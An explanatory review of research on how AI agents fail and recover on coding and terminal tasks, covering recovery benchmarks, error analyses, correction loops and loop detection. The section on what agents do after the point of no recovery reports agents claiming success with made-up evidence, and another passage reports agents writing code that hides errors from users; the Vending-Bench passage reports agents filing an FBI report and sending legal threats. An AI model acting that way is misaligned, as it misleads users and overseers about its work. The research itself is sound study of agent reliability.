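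Five models took part: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. They averaged 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start, but only 11.2% when they took over a failed attempt. Letta then varied what the new agent received, to separate damage to the environment from the effect of a misleading history:

| What the new agent inherited | Result |
|---|---|
| The altered environment alone | Well below a clean start |
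| The environment and a summary of the earlier actions | Worse |
| The environment and the full record of the earlier actions | Worst |

In the first condition, the agent knew nothing about the failed attempt. The environment was the same in all three conditions, so the further losses in the other two came from the history. In these tests, a record of what had already failed did more harm than good, even though it could have helped the agent avoid repeating the failure.

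The rankings changed as well. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first from a clean start, with 34.8%, but third in recovery. GPT-5 scored 20.2% from a clean start but ranked first in recovery. Letta's explanation is that recovery is a separate ability, which depends on how easily an earlier failure distracts the model. A model that solves fresh problems well may rely too much on the record of the failed attempt, where another model might check the files.

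That is plausible, but a comparison of five models can't establish it. GPT-5's clean score may also have understated its ability, much as Terminal-Bench's harness and time limit later limited GPT-5.4's performance. If so, GPT-5's rise in the rankings would partly reflect a baseline that was too low.

The fall from 26.3% to 11.2% should also be read with some caution. Letta removed the tasks that gpt-4o-mini had solved, which were probably among the easiest, so the remaining tasks would have been somewhat harder even from a clean start. The models were also trying to recover from the mistakes of a much weaker model. A strong model's own mistakes may be less crude and more convincing, which could make them harder to recover from.

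A record of failed attempts can also help an agent. *LEAF* (2026) tested agents that control robots and found that keeping the record of earlier attempts consistently helped. In cases with a single hidden cause, the agent succeeded only with the record 20% of the time and only without it 1% of the time. These results may differ from Recovery-Bench's because of the quality of the record, since *LEAF*'s agents drew on their own attempts while Recovery-Bench's had to read gpt-4o-mini's.

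Letta does not appear to have published Recovery-Bench results for any 2026 model. The company's leaderboard, last updated in February 2026, covers another Letta benchmark, *Context-Bench*, which tests how well agents find and reason about information in files. *ContinuityBench*, a newer framework with a related design, interrupts a task partway through and resumes it with different amounts of history, but the interruption doesn't have to follow a mistake.

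### Does recovery decide which runs succeed?

In February 2026, Snorkel AI, which builds datasets and test environments for AI developers, analysed about 4,000 coding agent errors for *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover*. The errors came from 1,805 runs on 99 coding tasks by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A language model read the logs, classified each error and judged whether the agent had recovered from it.

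Runs that passed averaged 2.09 errors, and runs that failed averaged 2.71. The recovery rates differed more, at 95.0% in passed runs and 73.5% in failed ones. Snorkel concluded that recovering from errors matters more than avoiding them.

Some of this gap exists almost by definition, because an unrepaired error that breaks the finished work makes the run fail. The labels may also widen it, because a language model may be more likely to label an agent as never having recovered when the model is given the run's failed outcome.

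Differences in task difficulty are a bigger problem. Suppose every agent were equally good at recovery. On easy tasks, most errors would be things like mistyped commands, which nearly any agent can fix. Hard tasks would involve more crashes and unreachable servers, which an agent often can't fix, and more of those runs would fail. The passed runs would then show a higher recovery rate even though no agent was better at recovering.

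Snorkel's own figures make this a serious possibility. Agents recovered from 85% of errors in calling commands but only 35% of network errors. They recovered from every unmet software dependency, but from 16% of the 38 cases in which a server's name could not be found.

Failed runs had an average of 2.71 errors, of which 26.5% went unrepaired, or 0.72 per run. At least 28% of the failed runs must therefore have had no unrepaired errors and failed for some other reason. Those agents may have run out of time, or written code that was wrong but produced no error message. Most of the errors Snorkel describes do produce one, so its analysis may have missed the kind of error that agents find hardest to notice.

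Comparing the models with each other supports Snorkel's argument better. Claude Opus 4.5 made 2.09 errors per task and recovered from 87.0% of them, while Nemotron 3 Nano made 2.97 and recovered from 70.2%. Task difficulty can't easily explain that difference because the models worked on the same pool of tasks, although a weaker model may make errors that are harder to repair.

A proper test would hold the task and the model fixed and change only the error or the chance to recover from it. *UndoBench* (2026) runs the same task with and without a planted fault, which separates an agent's ability to do the task from its ability to recover. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) restarts failed runs of computer-use agents from chosen earlier points. For coding, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replays runs on SWE-bench Verified, applies the known correct fix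 after each step and reruns the tests. If the fix still works, the run was still recoverable at that point. Snorkel's comparison doesn't isolate recovery in this way, so it can't show how many more runs would pass if agents recovered better.

### The arithmetic of recovery

A simple calculation shows why recovery could matter so much on long jobs. Suppose that each step has probability *p* of containing an error, that the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, and that one unrepaired error ruins the run. A step then leaves an unrepaired error with probability *p*(1 − *r*). If the *n* steps are independent, the chance that the run succeeds is

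(1 − *p*(1 − *r*))^*n*

With an error in 5% of steps, the formula gives these success rates:

| Steps | No recovery | 90% of errors repaired | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 8% | 78% |

Raising the share of errors an agent repairs from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the unrepaired errors. On a 500-step job, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors usually fails, while one that repairs 99% usually succeeds.

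In the formula, though, halving the error rate has the same effect as halving the share of errors left unrepaired. Either change raises success on a 100-step job from 61% to 78%.

Assuming 100 steps per run, the same formula applied to Snorkel's figures predicts 76% success for Claude Opus 4.5 and 41% for Nemotron 3 Nano. Nemotron's predicted success would rise to 68% with Opus's recovery rate, but only to 54% with Opus's error rate. These are illustrations, not measured scores, but they suggest that recovery accounts for more of the gap between these two models than error rate does.

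The recovery rate depends on how often an agent notices, diagnoses and repairs its errors. An agent that succeeds at each of these three stages 97% of the time, given success at the earlier ones, recovers from 91% of its errors. An agent that notices only half of its errors can recover from at most half, so its chance of finishing the 100-step job is at most about 8%.

Real steps aren't independent. One error can make later ones more likely, and an error usually becomes harder to repair as more work builds on it. Both effects make the formula too optimistic.

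Other departures make it too pessimistic. Suppose an agent repairs 99% of its errors on half of its tasks and 81% on the other half. The average is still 90%, but over 100 steps the agent succeeds on 95% of the first group and 38% of the second, or 67% overall, compared with 61% in the table. Some errors are also harmless, and a single test run near the end can expose several errors at once.

The formula also does not count the extra steps each repair takes. An agent with a time limit could recover from every error and still not finish.

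## How an early mistake becomes a failed run

On a long job, a single unrepaired error can ruin the run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced failed runs step by step to find where each one went wrong. The runs were attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks by seven models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four open models (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B).

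Each model ran in three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus 2), for a total of 21 combinations. The researchers kept 89 tasks that nearly all the combinations had completed. This gave them 1,794 runs, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run. Two people then independently checked every failed run and settled disagreements by discussion.

### Three marks in a failed run

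The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run:

| Mark | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The wrong step that led to the eventual failure | 7 |
| Point of no recovery | The step after which the agent never got back on course | about 12 |
| First visible sign | The first outward evidence of the problem, such as an error message | about 16 |

The decisive error isn't always the agent's first error, because the agent may have repaired earlier ones. In half of the failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps.

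The table seems to give an agent five steps to put the decisive error right, but the median recovery window was only one step. Both figures are correct, because each median in the table comes from ranking all the runs separately. Three invented runs show how this works:

| Run | Decisive error | Point of no recovery | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | step 2 | step 12 | 10 steps |
| B | step 7 | step 8 | 1 step |
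| C | step 12 | step 13 | 1 step |
| Median | step 7 | step 12 | 1 step |

The window between the decisive error and the point of no recovery varied widely in length. In 39% of the failed runs, both came at the same step. In 44%, the window lasted at least three steps, and in 239 runs, about a fifth, it lasted more than ten.

The median for the first visible sign leaves out runs that never showed one, and in some runs the sign came before the point of no recovery. The table therefore doesn't show that runs typically look healthy for another four steps after they can no longer recover.

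### Two failed runs

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository, a folder whose changes are tracked by the program Git. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. At step 6, it tried to create a Git branch, again saw no output, and started building the site in the wrong folder. The annotators marked step 6 as the point of no recovery. The agent kept writing pages until step 23, when it tried to record the files in Git and got the message "not a git repository".

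In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory at /srv/shared. It tried using sudo, which runs a command with an administrator's rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". The error means only that sudo isn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission.

Its next attempt joined two commands so that the second would run only if the first succeeded. The first created the directory, and the second used sudo to create a group of users. The second command failed with "sudo: not found" again, so the first must have created the directory, but the agent read the message as another refusal. It eventually set up the directory and its access rules in the wrong place, inside its own home folder. That folder was /root, the administrator's home folder, so the agent almost certainly had full permission from the start.

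The first agent had no error message to read, and the second misread a clear one. Agents can also write code that hides errors. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, found that agents did this repeatedly when it used five coding tools to build more than 15 applications in late 2025. In one journal app, when a request for a summary failed, the user still saw "Generating…" while the error went to a console that most users never open.

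### What causes the decisive error

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause:

| Group | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
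| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge | 24.0% |
| | Failing to carry out a reasonable strategy | 8.8% |
| Environment and other (9.4%) | Outside obstacles | 8.8% |
| | Anything else | 0.6% |

They conclude that agents fail more often by misusing information than by lacking the ability to do the task. Misuse accounted for the largest share of failures in all 21 combinations, ranging from 44% to 80%.

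The two groups are hard to separate, though. The sudo mistake counts as misuse because the agent could have checked its permissions. But the mistake could also be classed as missing knowledge, because an agent that knew what the message meant would not have made it.

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of false beliefs more directly by correcting them. They ran four open models, including Qwen3.8-27B from August 2026 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from September, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna then checked the factual claims about the task in each model's written reasoning. At least 9.6% of the claims were false, most often because they misdescribed how existing code behaves. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a method to reject invalid database settings and claimed that the program would call it automatically. The program never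 called it, so it kept accepting invalid settings.

Of the 188 incorrect patches (sets of code changes), 127 had a defect that the researchers could trace to a false claim. They replayed those runs to just before the agent submitted its work, corrected one false claim and asked for a revision. The agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, so it usually had the skill to write the right code. But it also learned from the correction where to look, which makes the repair easier than it would be for an agent working alone. Only 11.5% of the corrections made the whole task pass. The others often fell short because the patch had other defects.

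False claims are a poor warning sign by themselves, since 96.7% of the successful runs contained at least one. Even in failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 led to a defect. Agents often discovered the truth later, or wrote a patch that didn't depend on the claim.

### After the point of no recovery

Most of the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied kept working long after the run was lost. The annotators recorded what each agent mainly did with its remaining steps:

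| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most steps when they tried to fix the wrong problem. They had detected an error but misdiagnosed it, and each new fix seemed reasonable given that diagnosis.

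Agents made up evidence at some point in 26% of the failed runs, including some they spent mostly on something else. In 84% of these cases, they began at or after the point of no recovery, so the made-up evidence was usually a response to a failing run rather than the cause of the failure.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. A successful recovery took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for an unsuccessful attempt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents should cap their repair efforts, although a hard problem may need a longer repair.

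Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). The agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. The researchers infer that recovery depends more on acting on an error than on seeing it.

I think this contrast overstates the difference. In failed runs, the researchers counted only responses that came before the point of no recovery. In 39% of those runs the decisive error was itself that point, so no response to the signs that followed could count. In successful runs, a response could count whenever it came. Some of the gap therefore comes from the counting method, though the researchers' figures don't show how much.

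### Could a monitor have caught these failures?

If the agent doesn't notice that a run is going wrong, a separate monitor might. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor on 600 runs, half of which had failed. They cut each run at several points and gave the model the steps before each cut. The model had to judge whether the run was already past recovery, without knowing how it ended.

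The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it missed most of the lost runs. It caught 18.2% of them when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. At best, it flagged 8.7% of failures while the run could still recover.

Knowing the requirements helped the monitor most when the agent had broken one of them, raising the detection rate from 3% to 22%. For failures caused by the environment, the rate rose only from 38% to 42%, because the trouble was already visible in the agent's behaviour. For example, GPT-5 built its website in an ordinary folder, which looks fine unless the monitor knows that the site belongs in the repository.

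In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on SWE-bench Verified runs to monitor agents and predict whether they would eventually fail. They set it to wrongly stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Across four models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3 Flash, the monitor reduced the text that agents processed by 14.6% to 20.4%. But it raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, so it mostly reduces the processing wasted on failing runs and does not address the early mistakes.

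### The problem with hindsight

The annotators could place the point of no recovery only because they knew how each run had ended. It marks where the agent stopped making progress on that attempt, and another attempt from the same point might have succeeded. When GPT-5 saw the Git error at step 23, it had a finished website in the wrong folder. Moving the files into the repository might still have saved the run, 17 steps after the supposed point of no recovery.

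In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model sometimes solved. They restarted the agent from many points in each run, about 331 times per run, and counted how often it succeeded.

Let *V*ₜ be the agent's chance of success if it continues from the end of step *t*. The loss at step *t* is then

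*V*ₜ₋₁ − *V*ₜ

A failed run ends with zero chance of success, so the losses across its steps add up to *V*₀, the chance of success at the start. The decisive step is the one with the largest loss. Shen and colleagues placed the point of no return where the chance of success fell below 15% and stayed there, with 95% confidence at each point.

Their results support the finding that runs go wrong early. The largest loss typically came 28% of the way through a run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest loss.

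A single decisive error was less common than Zhao and colleagues' method assumes. One step accounted for at least half of the loss in only 17 of the 47 runs. In the other 30, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 2,518 labelled runs by Claude, GPT, Gemini and several open models. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point.

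Shen and colleagues also found that reading a run is a poor way to find the step where the chance of success drops most. Four OpenAI models identified that step in 7 of 188 answers, and a human annotator identified it in 2 of 30 runs. In one run, the agent's chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when it began looking in the wrong part of the code. Three of the models chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full.

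These labels aren't a direct test of Zhao and colleagues' annotations, because the labellers were looking for the first mistake, which may not be the decisive one. Even the restarts can't always identify the exact step; in simulations, Shen and colleagues' full procedure found it only 28% of the time.

Still, I would treat "step 7" as approximate. Zhao and colleagues' two annotators agreed closely, but both started from the same draft by Claude, which may have drawn them towards the same answers. Two people can also agree on the most visible mistake when an earlier one caused the failure.

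Whether a mistake ruins a run also depends on the kind of task. Rahman and colleagues found that agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases on software repair tasks, yet solved 72% of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench tasks, the agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%. The researchers attribute this difference to the tests that come with software projects, which can expose an error and confirm a repair. Zhao and colleagues used only Terminal-Bench, so their results may be too pessimistic for projects with good tests.

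Errors also tended to cluster. On the software tasks, Rahman and colleagues found that 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, but 40.4% were wrong after an incorrect one. Part of that difference must come from hard tasks, where errors are common anyway. Still, the simple recovery formula assumes that steps are independent, which is far from true here.

### Finding the right code and still failing

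Some runs go wrong late, after the agent has found the right code or even written the right fix. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 runs by seven models with the known correct fixes.

In two of the harnesses, agents using the five stronger models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, edited the right functions in 60–69% of their failures on SWE-bench Verified but still got the fix wrong. The researchers examined 914 such failures from one harness and classified 39.7% of them as "coherence collapse", in which an agent reaches the right code and then abandons or breaks its own progress.

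That name fits some of the cases better than others. In about three-quarters of them, the agent edited the right file at least three times and kept none of the edits, and it may never have been close to a fix. In the other 97 runs, it wrote something similar to the correct fix and later changed or overwrote it. In five of those 97, the agent had written exactly the correct fix, and all five fixes passed the tests when the researchers restored them.

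In one of the five, Qwen3-32B tried to fix a bug in the web framework Django. At step 34 the agent correctly changed the code to check a text field's length only if the field had a maximum. Fourteen steps later it tried to make the same fix again and deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. Its final submission contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

In this run, the agent solved the task at step 34, so no early mistake can explain why the run failed. Run length doesn't generally explain such failures either, because agents lost a nearly correct fix about as often in short runs as in long ones.

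Agents still struggle to find the right code in some projects. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 on tasks in four programming languages, it had found and edited the right functions in only 31% of its failed attempts, compared with 68% on SWE-bench Verified. *LoLBench* (2026) tested 28 agents on large software systems, and 19 of them failed most often because they couldn't locate the relevant code.

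### Do newer models fail in the same way?

The agents in *Failure as a Process* were weak by current standards, with pass rates from 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in MiniSWE to 45% for GPT-5 in OpenHands. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 87.6% in Terminus 2, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). The two sets of tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But a model that passes most tasks has probably stopped making many of the simpler mistakes, so its remaining failures could have a different mix of causes.

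Agents still often fail at harder tasks. When Terminal-Bench 3.0 was released, the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, passed 34.4% of the tasks.

False claims have remained a common cause of failure in newer open models. Wang, Huang and colleagues traced 77% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures to a false claim, compared with 67% for its September 2026 successor. For Qwen, the share rose from 57% in the April model to 69% in the August model. Both newer models solved more tasks than their predecessors, but they also made more false claims in total because they reasoned at much greater length.

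Agents' ability to notice errors may be improving more slowly than their overall success rate. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary desktop programs. Success from a clean start rose from 5.1% for OpenCUA-72B to 85.0% for GPT-5.5, while the rate of noticing errors unprompted rose by only 17.5 percentage points, to at most 37.7%. The comparison somewhat understates the stronger model's ability to notice errors, because its remaining failures involved harder faults. Any easy faults it noticed and repaired would not appear among its failures.

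## Correction loops

An agent that notices an error may still get stuck in a correction loop, a series of repair attempts that brings the work no closer to a fix. These loops take three forms, and a safeguard against one may not work against the others.

The simplest loop is the exact repeat. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as making the same tool call with the same inputs and getting the same result. In one run, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It requested the next unvisited server three times without marking it as visited, so it got the same coordinates each time.

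In a wrong-diagnosis loop, the agent tries different repairs without reconsidering its mistaken idea of the cause. Suppose the hotel's website still shows the wrong number of nights because the server is running an old copy of the code. An agent that blames time zones might convert the dates one way, then another, then store them differently. Each repair would make sense if time zones were the cause. Zhao and colleagues found that 39% of the wasted steps they counted went to repairing the wrong problem.

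In a damage loop, each repair breaks something else. *Repair as Representational Work*, a 2026 study of AI-assisted development, describes one that began with a request to add file icons. The icons did not appear, and the file preview stopped working. The repair to the preview then removed the line numbers. Five of the study's 13 code-generation cases contained a chain like this.

Damage can outpace repair. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) examined models that review and fix the same code until they find no more bugs, and found that they can break working code at a much higher rate than they repair faulty code. Suppose each round repairs a share *r* of the faulty programs and breaks a share *d* of the working ones. If the rounds continue, the share of working programs approaches

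*r* / (*r* + *d*)

With *r* at 10% and *d* at 20%, only a third of the programs end up working, even if all of them worked at the start.

Agents later fix some of the security problems that their own repairs introduce. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) followed repeated repairs to code that configures servers and networks. Of 2,639 security checks that a repair had caused to fail, 36.6% passed again later, usually after the next round of repairs.

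### Loop or persistence?

An agent that fails ten times in a row may be making progress rather than looping. Suppose a page loads slowly for one of twelve equally likely reasons, and the agent tests them one at a time. Its first attempt has a 1 in 12 chance of success. After ten failures, only two causes are left, so the next attempt has a 1 in 2 chance. A developer watching this run would see only failures, even though each one ruled out a cause.

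A failed repair rules out a suspected cause only if the repair would have worked had the diagnosis been right. If an agent blames a bug on time zones but gets the conversion wrong, time zones could still be the cause. The agent also has to remember what it has ruled out. If the real cause was not among those it considered, failed repairs are useful only if they lead it to look for others.

It is hard to say how often agents get stuck. *Pairing Matters* (2026) classified 1,100 failed runs by lightweight coding agents. The largest category, at 35.1%, was "no-progress loops or budget exhaustion", but that also includes agents that were making progress when they ran out of budget.

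### Past errors in the context

One proposed cause of loops is that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Models learn mostly by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this effect self-conditioning.

The researchers tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn, and the model added that word's number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total correctly, so an early mistake did not automatically make later answers wrong.

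Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 were nearly perfect when the history was correct but got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not get less accurate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct answers over likely continuations, or because they worked out each turn without using their earlier answers.

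Asking models to recheck the total each turn did not reliably fix their errors. Rechecking helped Gemma 3 at first but used up its context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Adding numbers is very different from debugging. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They paused the agent partway through a task, inserted failed actions that had changed nothing in the house, and let it continue. Three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, but neutral text of the same length lowered it by nearly 6. Across all comparisons, the errors themselves accounted for a drop of only 1.9 to 3.8 points.

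The gap in ordinary runs was much larger. The agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% of the time when failed actions made up at least 40% of the history's text. Much of that gap probably reflects differences in task difficulty.

Mistakes in the context still affect some newer models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that they reduced performance on coding problems by 40%, even for strong models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, these models had no outside feedback such as test results.

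### Why later repairs succeed less often

Repeated debugging brings diminishing returns. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave 18 models an initial attempt and up to five repairs on the short Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark. They modelled the effectiveness of attempt *t* as

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ *e*^(−*λt*)

Here *E*₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, and a larger *λ* means a faster decline. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, *λ* was 1.33, so each attempt was about a quarter as effective as the one before. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it was 0.46, so each attempt was about 63% as effective as the one before. Most models lost 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

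This decline could occur even if the models didn't get worse at debugging, because they tend to fix the easy bugs first. Suppose a model has an 80% chance per attempt of fixing each of 50 easy bugs, and a 10% chance of fixing each of 50 hard ones. The first attempt fixes 45% of the bugs, the second fixes 23% of those remaining, and the third fixes 13% of those still left. The success rate falls by 70%, although the model's chance of fixing each bug hasn't changed.

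Adnan and Kuhn's restart experiment is better evidence that something goes wrong during repeated repair. They cleared the conversation partway through and gave the model only the original problem, without increasing the total number of attempts. All nine models they list did better with at least one of the two restart times tested. Llama 3.1 8B went from solving 72.6% of the problems to 82.3%, but Devstral solved only one more problem, rising from 94.5% to 95.1%. The problems were the same with and without the restart, so their difficulty can't explain the gains.

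Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided the decay because it solved 93.9% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt and the rest within about two attempts. HumanEval is therefore too easy to show whether strong models' repairs decay on harder work.

Repairs raised the score of phi4-reasoning by 22 points and that of the ordinary phi4 by 10, but phi4-reasoning had many more failures to repair. It solved only 59.1% of the problems at first, compared with 83.5% for phi4, and eventually fixed 54% of its initial failures, while phi4 fixed 59%. Adnan and Kuhn take the larger gain as a sign of more sustained debugging, but phi4-reasoning's lower repair rate makes the gain weaker evidence that reasoning helps.

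### How a wrong belief steers the search

An agent tends to look for evidence in the places its current diagnosis suggests. If the diagnosis is wrong, the agent may find details that fit it, miss the evidence that would have corrected it, and become more likely to keep pursuing the wrong cause.

*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests agents on bugs in distributed systems, which run across several computers. In one case, the crucial clue was a BufferUnderflowException error in a log file. Agents opened the file early in both successful and failed runs. In the successful runs, they searched it for the word "Exception", while in the failed runs they looked at particular lines or searched for entries about elections, in which the computers choose a leader. Agents often restricted their search to one folder too early and then settled on a coherent but wrong explanation.

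*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) measured this tendency in agents that ran experiments to find the fault in an organism. Of the 6,596 experiments they chose, 24.1% could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, only slightly more than the 19.2% expected from choosing at random.

But nearly all of them came across distinguishing evidence anyway, and they typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing it. Most still reached the wrong diagnosis, so in this study they had more trouble using the evidence than finding it.

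Some newer models resist wrong beliefs much better than others. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a wrong hypothesis before they began searching. The worst-affected model lost 43.5 percentage points of accuracy, but the study detected no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Prompting agents to look for opposing evidence didn't always help, because they could open it and still answer wrongly. In *DERELAB* (2026), which tests reasoning about rules with exceptions, most models favoured evidence that fitted their existing beliefs. Switching on reasoning almost eliminated this bias in Qwen3-32B.

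### Collapses before the context is full

Agents can get stuck in loops even when their context isn't full. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it made money in only three of its five runs.

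The collapses usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. It could have waited, but in its shortest run Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent its supplier increasingly severe legal threats, and eventually gave it one second to issue a refund. Agents rarely recovered, although Gemini 2.0 Flash did after hundreds of messages, when it noticed the date on an email and realised that its stock had arrived.

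The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of their history. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after this context filled up, but Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. A full context can't have caused the collapses that happened before it filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. The amount of text may still matter, because nine averages from five runs each are not much data, and GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory.

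Compaction makes exact repeats more common. Chen and colleagues tested models on CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that need many tool calls. Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarised anything beyond 4,096 tokens, a very low limit for a coding agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate nearly tripled under compaction. When the researchers deleted the record of Qwen3-8B's latest action, it repeated that action 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was kept. Yet in a quarter of the compacted runs, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

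### How harnesses detect loops

Exact repeats are the easiest loops to detect because a simple program can count them. The harness OpenHands flags an agent when the same action produces the same result four times, or an error three times. It also checks for two actions that keep alternating. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, counts identical tool calls even when the model uses other tools in between, but restarts the count when the inputs change.

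These detectors can easily miss a wrong-diagnosis loop. The agent that blames time zones writes a different edit each time, so no edit counts as a repeat. They can also miss a damage loop, because both the edits and the errors keep changing.

Exact matching can also raise false alarms. Running the same tests after every edit is good practice, but OpenRouter's published rule seems to count it as repetition. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) avoids this by counting an action as a repeat only if the agent's situation is also unchanged. But on a coding task, each failed repair changes the files, so this stricter rule would also miss the other two kinds of loop.

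With compaction on, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a repeat and 12% of the others, though task difficulty may explain some of that gap. Stopping exact repeats doesn't necessarily make a run succeed. When Chen and colleagues blocked duplicate calls, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.3%. Training the model against repetition cut its share of looping runs to 6.1%, but raised success only to 25.9%. This model seems to have repeated itself mostly because it couldn't work out a useful next step. The same training helped Qwen3-32B more, raising its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

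Other detectors use looser criteria. *Wink* (2026), a paper on coding agents in everyday use, also counts similar calls, repeated edits to one file and failed attempts to fix the agent's own errors as loops. These criteria cover more kinds of loop, but they may also flag an agent that edits one file many times while making progress.

*TokenEconomizer* (2026) therefore adds a second check. When a simple rule suspects a loop, another model reads a digest of the agent's last 24 actions. It must decide whether the agent is repeating the same kind of edit and failure, or whether the failures are changing and the problem is narrowing. It should let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress.

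This is close to the right question, but the digest leaves out the task and the contents of the files, so the second model can't check the diagnosis. It's also unclear what a change in the failures means, because a damage loop produces new failures every round.

### Repair again or start afresh?

Restarting makes sense when a new attempt on the remaining budget is more likely to succeed than another repair. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has used 20,000 of its 75,000 tokens. Restarting leaves it 55,000 tokens but discards everything it has learned about the project.

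A restart rule should also do better than restarting at random, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. A monitor that has only learned to recognise hard tasks may predict failure well, but it will restart runs that are likely to fail again.

A restart can discard an agent's diagnosis, its conversation, its edits or all three. Replacing the diagnosis may help most. *PAUSE* (2026) resumed 223 failed runs from a point before the agent had edited any source code. When the agent simply continued, it solved 9 of the tasks. When it received a new plan from GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 79 if it kept its history and 81 if it started over. Across the full benchmark, the agent used a third fewer tokens when it kept its history. But these histories contained no failed edits, so clearing the conversation might help more after a long series of bad repairs.

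Coding agents can do better when they restart with a cleared conversation but keep their earlier edits. In their restart experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, Wang, Lyu and colleagues found that this raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. When they discarded the edits too, the rate was only 66.8%.

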